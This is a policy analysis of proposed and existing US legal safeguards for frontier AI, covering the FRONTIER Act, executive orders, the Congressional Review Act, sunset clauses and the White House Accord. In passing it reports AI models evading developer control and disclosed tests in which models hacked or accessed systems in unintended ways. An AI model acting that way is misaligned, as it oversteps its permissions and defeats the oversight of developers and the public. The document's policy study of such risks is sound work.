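# Legal safeguards for advanced AI in the United States: what a durable framework would need

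## Where American law on frontier AI stands

As of December 2026, most US rules for companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are only proposals. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump has signed an executive order on advanced models, and six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Several bills and drafts are competing in Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Whether these measures will still bind developers some years from now depends a good deal on their legal form.

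### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

A federal statute begins as a bill introduced by a member of the House or Senate. The chamber refers the bill to one or more committees, and most bills never get further. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes under current rules. If both chambers pass the same text, it goes to the president, whose veto stops it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it lapses, so its sponsors have to start over with a new bill. This process makes a statute hard to pass and also hard to undo, because undoing it takes another statute unless the courts strike it down or Congress gave it an expiry date.

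Before introducing a bill, sponsors often publish an outline of what it would do or a discussion draft, which has full legislative text but no bill number or formal standing in either chamber. Several current AI proposals are still at one of these stages.

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under power granted by Congress. The statute creating the agency determines what it may require, and of whom. A company that thinks a rule goes further than the statute allows can sue, and a court that agrees will set the rule aside. Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code sets out the usual procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send in written comments, and the agency must consider them before it publishes a final rule with a statement of its reasons. This commonly takes more than a year for a contested rule, and lawsuits may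 follow.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, would use this procedure. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official 180 days to issue three sets of rules, which is quick for notice and comment. It also shows how tightly a statute can limit an agency. The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

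The president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, to direct how the executive branch uses powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give it. An order cannot give an agency new power over private companies or set a fine that no statute provides for, and any later president can revoke it. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, shifts federal AI policy from broader safety concerns toward cybersecurity and national security, according to Legis1's summary of a July report by the Congressional Research Service. The order leaves Congress to decide whether voluntary frameworks and the agencies' existing powers are enough.

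### Frontier models, developers and catastrophic risk

A law aimed at the most capable models has to settle which models those are. The FRONTIER Act starts from the foundation model, an AI model with broad training data, general output and the capacity to adapt to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The count takes in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a developer cannot stay under the line by splitting the work into stages. (The text dated July 22 prints the number as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has 10²⁶, plainly what the drafters meant.)

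Computing power is used here as a stand-in for capability. It is useful to drafters because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the models the drafters had in mind.

The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, even if it has not released or sold anything. The bill also sets two higher tiers, which depend on money.

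| Tier | Gross revenue, past 36 months | AI development spending, past 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Both figures include the developer's affiliates, and a company must pass both tests to move up. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model it deploys; large ones would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit; very large ones would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended this approach as a way to reach the handful of companies at the frontier and spare startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan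 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One odd result of the revenue test is that a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on development but sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier, however capable its models.

The harm that these duties address is catastrophic risk. In the bill this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

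- the model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Frontier law in this sense is narrow, and its advocates want it to be. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere (other than from another foundation model), the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the test applies to one incident at a time, ten thousand small frauds by AI agents would probably not meet it, however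 large the total loss, unless a regulator or a court treated them as one event. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the AI issues that candidates campaigned on in November 2026 were job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Those issues mostly fall outside the definition too.

### The proposals

On March 20 the White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. It recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and stop states from regulating AI development. For frontier models, it recommends little more than ensuring that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do.

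The House has gone furthest in drafting legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft paired frontier rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the two introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors, for a total of three members from each party. The bill's override of state law was narrower than the draft's. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, had been uneasy about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Suhas Subramanyam,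 a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was less enthusiastic. He described it as "not perfect" and "only the first step", and argued mainly that it could pass.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not passed. The House referred it to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with full text to follow, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. The updated version may well replace H.R. 9925.

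On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a second House proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It addresses some of the same subjects, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, but takes the opposite position on state law. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could be stricter. The sponsors later released a discussion draft, which Beyer's office announced on December 2 in a release on Targeted News Service.

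A narrower House Science Committee (2026) draft from June 22 concerns the government's own capacity. It would require the Commerce Department by statute to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

The Senate has made less of its work public. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would place a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote that he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on legislation about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The senators had not released the text, but AI companies and advocacy groups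 were sending Senate staff comments on it, Semafor reported. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In mid-September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation of theirs, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Around the end of that month, a Republican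 objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate can pass a bill quickly and without a recorded vote only if no senator objects. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has planned to go much further, with a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development.

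Two other proposals matter because of who wrote them. In early October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risk on the same day that a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee. A draft bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also leaked in October. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

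### The congressional calendar

The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. H.R. 9925 and every other bill that has not become law by then will lapse. The date matters less for the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision, because a discussion draft or a summary is not a pending bill.

In its alert of November 17, WilmerHale put the new Democratic majorities at 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few seats not yet counted. Democrats can now choose committee chairs, issue subpoenas and pass bills through the House without Republican help, but they cannot enact a statute alone. Ending debate in the Senate would take four or five Republican votes, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so for the next two years a frontier AI statute needs either his acceptance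 or a large number of Republicans willing to override his veto.

It is hard to judge what the White House would accept. The March framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body, and the FRONTIER Act would create a new official with power to make rules. That official would sit inside the existing Commerce Department, however, which may be enough to satisfy the White House. The framework also predates the Accord, in which the administration asked AI companies for safety commitments it had not sought in the spring.

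## What makes a legal safeguard last

A legal safeguard is durable if it keeps working through changes of government, technology and political attention. Staying on the books is not enough, since a law can remain in force while nobody carries it out. Durability in this sense has four parts:

- legal: how hard it is to repeal or cancel the safeguard, and whether it ends on a set date;
- institutional: whether someone with the necessary staff, money and authority still carries it out;
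- technical: whether its definitions and tests still fit the technology;
- political: whether anyone with influence defends it.

A safeguard can lose any one of these and keep the other three, at least for a while. In July 2023, the federal security program for high-risk chemical plants had inspectors, working rules and the support of the main industry groups. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The program's legal authority still expired, and the inspections stopped.

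The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to tell the government about cyberattacks and ransom payments, but the duty starts only when an agency issues a rule with the details. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule was still under White House review in late November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The reporting duty had therefore not taken effect, even though the statute had not been repealed. The FRONTIER Act would also depend on agency rules, so it could stall in the same way.

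Technical failure is usually slower. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. By its tenth year it still had both parties' support, but its definitions did not address AI or explicitly cover industrial control systems or home routers, which had become common targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists these gaps. The gaps are not fatal. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that one could argue the old wording covers much of what AI requires. But a company deciding whether to share information would have to rely on that argument holding up in court.

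The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offers good examples of political failure. Scheffler (2024) found that Congress or the courts had repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with very little public notice. Congress repealed the tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before it took effect. The tax was valid law and its target had not changed, but employers and unions disliked it and few people stood to gain visibly from it.

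### What it takes to undo each instrument

Legal durability is the easiest of the four parts to compare because each legal form has its own removal procedure. The table lists the forms from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company that made it | A decision by the company |
| Contract term | The parties | Renegotiation, termination or the end of the contract |
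| Executive order | Any later president | A signature |
| Guidance | The agency, or Congress | Usually just a notice of withdrawal |
| Regulation | The agency, a court or Congress | A new rulemaking, a successful lawsuit or a special resolution of Congress |
| Statute | Congress, or a court | A new statute, which usually needs 60 Senate votes, or a ruling that the law is unconstitutional |

The ranking is approximate in the middle. Courts can enforce a contract term while the contract lasts, which makes it stronger than a pledge, but the term binds only companies that do business with the government. An executive order can last for decades if no president objects to it, but a president can also revoke it in a day, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office. Guidance, an agency's non-binding explanation of how it interprets the law, ranks above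 an executive order only because the agency may take a while to withdraw it.

The ranking does not always hold, for two reasons. A regulation depends on the statute that authorizes it. When the chemical program's authority expired, its rules stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the agency could no longer enforce them. And a statute with an expiry clause is easier to remove than a regulation, because it ends if Congress does nothing.

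### The Congressional Review Act

An agency that wants to repeal its own regulation normally has to go through notice and comment again. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to overturn a new rule. Before the rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office. Members then have 60 days, counting only days when Congress is sitting, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president like any other bill, but senators cannot filibuster it during that period, so a simple majority is enough.

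A cancelled rule has no force, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law specifically authorizing it. Courts have not settled how similar a new rule must be for the bar to apply. In August 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to reconsider a ruling on the question by a panel of its judges (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*).

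The Act matters most after a change of president. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are over, the period restarts in the next session, so a new Congress can review rules from the previous president's last months. In 2024 this "lookback" period began on August 16. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that a president will rarely approve the repeal of his own administration's rules, but a successor from the other party with a supportive Congress can quickly cancel about five months of them.

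For twenty years Congress barely used its power to cancel agency rules under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists one cancellation before 2017, 15 in 2017 and 22 in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined. By the end of 2025, President Trump had signed 38 of the 42 resolutions enacted, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

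Nine of the 22 cancellations in 2025 did not follow the usual route, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Six were land management plans that the agency had never sent to Congress because it did not think they were rules. GAO decided that they were, and its decision started the Senate's clock, even though one plan dated from 2022. The other three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle standards. Congress cancelled them even though both GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the Act did not apply. In the analysis, Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, calls this a violation of the law. Even if it was legal, it is a problem for an AI regulator. A single verification body's license would normally fall outside the Act because it is a decision about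 one applicant, but the waivers were also decisions about one applicant.

Any given rule is still very unlikely to be overturned. Agencies had submitted more than 91,000 rules by 2025, and Congress had overturned 36 of them, about 0.04 percent, by June of that year, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*. Most rules are routine, though, and a contested AI rule would be at more risk than the average suggests. Finishing a rule before the lookback period offers better protection. The Biden administration finished its highest-profile rules early in 2024, before that period began, and Congress did not overturn them. Five of the 13 rules that Congress overturned by the usual route had court-ordered deadlines that fell late in the president's term.

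Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027. Rules issued within the bill's 180 days would be out around the end of that year, early enough that the next president and Congress could not cancel them with just 51 Senate votes. If the rulemaking took eighteen months, it would end in late 2028, and they could cancel the rules that way in early 2029. The Under Secretary would then still be required to write rules, but would be legally barred from writing the obvious ones.

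### How long laws and programs survive

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programs set up between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, and these rates were higher when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eliminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration.

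The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that a federal program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. Compounded over the decade, that means 34 to 40 percent of programs end or change form. This is at best a rough guide for frontier AI law. It combines endings with changes, some of which are surely improvements. Federal programs also mostly hand out money or services, which gives them grateful recipients, while a duty on a few AI developers would have none.

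Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) deals with a similar difference, following reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after they became law. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) points out that these reforms serve the general public and usually lack powerful interest groups behind them. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies and change who has an interest in the policy. Airline deregulation did this thoroughly. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around the new freedom. Soon no office remained to run the old system, and little of the industry wanted it back. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks but left in place the committees that could grant new ones, and those committees granted new breaks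 over the following years.

Programs can also create their own defenders. President Johnson expected older Americans to mobilize to protect Medicare once they had it, and Patashnik and Zelizer judge the program a tremendous political success. Frontier AI safeguards would struggle to win support this way, because their benefit is a catastrophe that does not happen, and nobody knows whether they would have been among the victims. The most likely defenders are people paid to do the work the safeguards require. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification bodies would have a commercial reason to defend the requirement to hire them, and large developers that had already paid to comply might not want a rival exempted. These defenders would also fight to keep a requirement that was no longer useful.

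In his work on the Affordable Care Act, Scheffler describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass can make the resulting law easier to dismantle. For example, an expiry clause may win over a legislator who doubts the bill, but the law must then be passed again to stay in force.

### The argument for expiry clauses

Expiry clauses also have a serious argument of their own, and it seems well suited to AI. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

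1. AI changes so fast that a rule written today will fit badly within a few years.
2. Congress seldom revisits a law unless something forces it to.
3. An expiry date forces it to, because the law ends if Congress does nothing.
4. Congress will use the occasion to improve the law, or let it end if it no longer helps.
5. An accidental lapse would do less harm than an outdated law left in force.

The claim about speed is hard to dispute. If the definitions in a cybersecurity law seemed dated within ten years, those in an AI law may seem dated in two or three. The claim about neglect also has some merit. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, complains that Congress seldom evaluates many federal programs and often keeps funding them after their authorization has ended. Expiry is much more serious for a regulatory law than for a spending program, because continued funding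 can sustain the program but cannot restore an expired power to inspect a company or to shield one from lawsuits.

An expiry date is meant to make Congress reconsider a law, but it also makes delay favor the law's opponents. Under current Senate rules, 41 senators can normally block the repeal of a law they support. Once the law has an expiry date, 41 senators who oppose it can end it by blocking its renewal. Even without 41 votes, a committee chair who will not schedule the renewal bill, or one senator who objects when time is short, may be enough to let the law expire.

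The more often a law must be renewed, the more likely it is to lapse. If Congress had a 90 percent chance of meeting each renewal deadline, a law that came up every two years would have a 59 percent chance of getting through ten years without a lapse.

### Chemical plant security, 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program regulated security at plants that held dangerous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, inspected the plants, required security plans and checked the names of people with access against the government's terrorist screening database. The House passed a two-year extension of the program, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on July 26, 2023, shortly before the summer recess. The program's authority ended on July 28.

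From that date CISA could not make plants report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their own security plans, as CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains. It could only offer voluntary help and encourage plants to keep their security measures. Each month about 160 inspections were missed and 9,000 names went unvetted, according to agency figures reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired chemicals that warranted tighter security.

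These numbers come from an agency that wanted its powers back, and they are counts of missed checks, not attacks. But more than a third of inspections had found a security gap, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*. At that rate, the lapse left more than 50 gaps undiscovered each month. Two trade groups for the regulated companies, the American Chemistry Council and the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates, also urged Congress to extend the program, Bulk Transporter reported. Six months after the lapse, Congress had still not acted and was unlikely to.

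The only recorded vote was almost unanimous in the program's favor, so it is hard to describe this as Congress reviewing a law and finding it no longer useful.

### Cyber information sharing, 2025

Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the government went into a shutdown. A temporary renewal ended the lapse on November 12 but ran out on January 30, 2026, during another partial shutdown. Congress renewed the law again on February 3, this time through the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Unless Congress acts by then, the law will lapse for a third time.

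Companies may still share threat information during a lapse. New exchanges lose the law's protections, including those against private lawsuits and antitrust claims, but exchanges from before the lapse remain covered (Mayer Brown, 2025). The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This helped companies that had risked continuing to share, but could not do much for those that had stopped on cautious legal advice.

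The consequences seem to have been milder than many people feared. A few weeks into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Daniel had not seen much change a year later either, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* reported that in-house professionals saw a chilling effect, with executives reassessing what they disclosed. None of these people gave figures for how much companies had shared before and after. Daniel noticed fewer federal cyber alerts, but he attributed this to cuts in staff and money. If he is right, part of the damage that year would have happened even if the law had been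 permanent.

The long dispute over renewal has had little to do with whether the law works. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has refused to support a long-term extension without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension and accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its acronym, CISA. Industry groups have asked Congress to extend the law through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it to the same year (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*).

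One argument for expiry clauses is that the deadline got Congress to look at the law again. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill with some changes, which it might not have done without a deadline. But the House had not voted on that bill by October 2026, and the short renewals have extended the law without updating it. Daniel would like a medium-term extension so that Congress has time to revise the definitions for AI. The repeated short extensions and lapses also make it hard for companies to plan, as DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned clients.

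These are only two cases, both well known because something went wrong, and Congress renews plenty of expiring laws on time. They still show that wide support does not guarantee renewal. Congress can restore a lapsed legal shield retroactively, but it cannot retroactively inspect a chemical plant or stop the release of a dangerous model whose weights are already on the internet. An expiry clause is therefore safer on a liability protection than on an inspection or stop power that the government might need at any time. An expiry date at the end of the fiscal year also ties the safeguard to the next fight over government funding.

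### Review without expiry

Congress can require a review of the law while keeping it in force regardless of the outcome. The statute might require the regulator or an outside commission to report every two years on whether the definitions still fit, which duties have helped find real problems and which have only produced paperwork. The National Taxpayers Union supports a general version of this idea, in which a bipartisan commission would examine selected agencies and recommend that Congress continue, reorganize or eliminate them.

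Congress can ignore the commission's report, whereas a fixed deadline creates a crisis, and legislators are used to working in crises. One remedy would be to borrow the fast track of the Congressional Review Act and guarantee the commission's recommendations a Senate vote that a minority could not block. The vote would keep most of the pressure to reconsider the law, and the law could not lapse by accident because it would continue if the vote failed. But this would allow 51 senators to weaken a safeguard that otherwise took 60 votes to change, so supporters of a strong law might prefer to risk an ignored report.

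Drafters can also reduce the need for review by writing more general definitions, an option the Congressional Research Service raises for the cyber law. But broader wording leaves companies less certain about what the law covers.

### The case against entrenchment

A bad rule does more harm the longer it lasts, so durability is worth having only if the rule is good. Congress would be writing a frontier AI law early, with little experience of what works, and the companies most involved in drafting it would be the ones it regulates. A mistaken rule might slow useful research, protect large developers from new competitors, or reassure the public with tests that no longer work. Durability also raises a democratic objection, because voters who elect a new majority expect it to be able to change policy, and a law that takes 60 Senate votes to amend can prevent that for years.

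How much weight this deserves depends on how well Congress can tell good rules from bad ones when a law comes up for renewal. Let p be the chance that a rule is good, b the yearly benefit if it is, and c the yearly cost if it is bad. Let r be the chance that Congress renews a good rule, and s the chance that it renews a bad one. After the expiry date, an expiring rule does better on average than a permanent one if

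(1 − p)(1 − s)c > p(1 − r)b.

The left side is the harm avoided when bad rules end, and the right side is the benefit lost when good rules end with them. Suppose 70 percent of rules are good, b and c are equal, and Congress renews 80 percent of good rules and half of bad ones. The permanent rule is then worth 0.40 of a good rule's yearly benefit and the expiring one 0.41, so the two designs are almost equal. If Congress renews only 60 percent of good rules, the expiring rule's value falls to 0.27. The comparison favors expiry because it assumes Congress would never repeal a permanent rule that turned out badly.

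Expiry will look attractive to people who expect AI regulation to do more harm than good, even if Congress is careless about renewals, because they will set p low or c high. People who think a safeguard might prevent a catastrophe will set b very high, which makes even a small chance of losing a good rule hard to accept. The chemical and cyber cases are evidence against assuming that r is close to 1, though they cannot settle the disagreement over p, b and c.

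The objection to entrenchment is also stronger for some provisions than for others. A detailed testing method fixed in a statute could easily be wrong within a few years, and correcting it would take another statute. Congress seems less likely to regret a duty to tell the government that someone has stolen a frontier model.

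## Executive orders and voluntary commitments

Since 2023, presidents of both parties have dealt with frontier AI mainly through executive orders and company pledges. An order cannot create new powers over private companies, but it can use existing ones or change the government's purchasing terms. A pledge has no legal force of its own, although a company that breaks one may violate existing law.

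### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety commitments from leading AI companies. It also said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation (announcement reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The administration issued the order three months later, but Congress has still not passed the legislation.

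Executive Order 14110 mostly assigned work to agencies, but one section imposed reporting requirements on developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that, among other things, lets the president demand information from companies in industries important to national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act also uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. Willfully refusing to answer a demand under the Defense Production Act is a crime.

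This duty was binding but limited by the statute behind it. The government could require a developer to report its test results, but the reporting power did not let it make the developer fix any problems. Critics objected that even requiring the reports stretched a law about wartime production.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. Revoking the order would not have automatically repealed a finished rule.

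Voluntary testing outlasted the stronger arrangement that the new president had promised to repeal. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, and both were still working with its testing unit, now CAISI, later in 2025. Everyone involved wanted the arrangement, since the companies got expert testing and the new administration wanted to know what the models could do. But the agreements were weak. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, they did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

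### Order 14409 and voluntary access

President Trump's Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show their models to the government. The process has four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
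2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the White House shortened the period after objections that review could turn into licensing. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners and are not a waiting period before public release. They are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. The order gives the government no power to delay a release if the tests go badly.

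Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It does not ban licensing, though it is often read that way. Congress could still create such a requirement, and a president could still try to base one on a different statute. Under section 5(c), nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government, so a citizen could not sue to make the NSA test a model.

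Most of the order's firm commands are to agencies, with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. Only one section threatens private persons with punishment. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under fraud and hacking statutes that were already in force.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could learn from it which abilities worry the government most. Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold that triggers a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US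 government should answer* proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review while the detailed tests stayed classified.

A second criticism is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes this objection and suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

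Secrecy also makes the framework less durable. A later administration could stop using it without outsiders noticing, and Congress would find it hard to turn an undisclosed procedure into law. The Congressional Research Service adds that large developers might decline to take part, the definition of covered models might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding.

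However, companies may not feel entirely free to decline. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor has a reason to accept an invitation, whatever the order's wording.

### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The main part is four "layers of controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants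 Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring must cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies also promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". This promise is ambitious because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models had done this. The Accord does not require a company to hold back a model that fails.

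The second layer requires the company to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that separately assesses the same controls. The Accord does not define "independent", and the company chooses the auditor.

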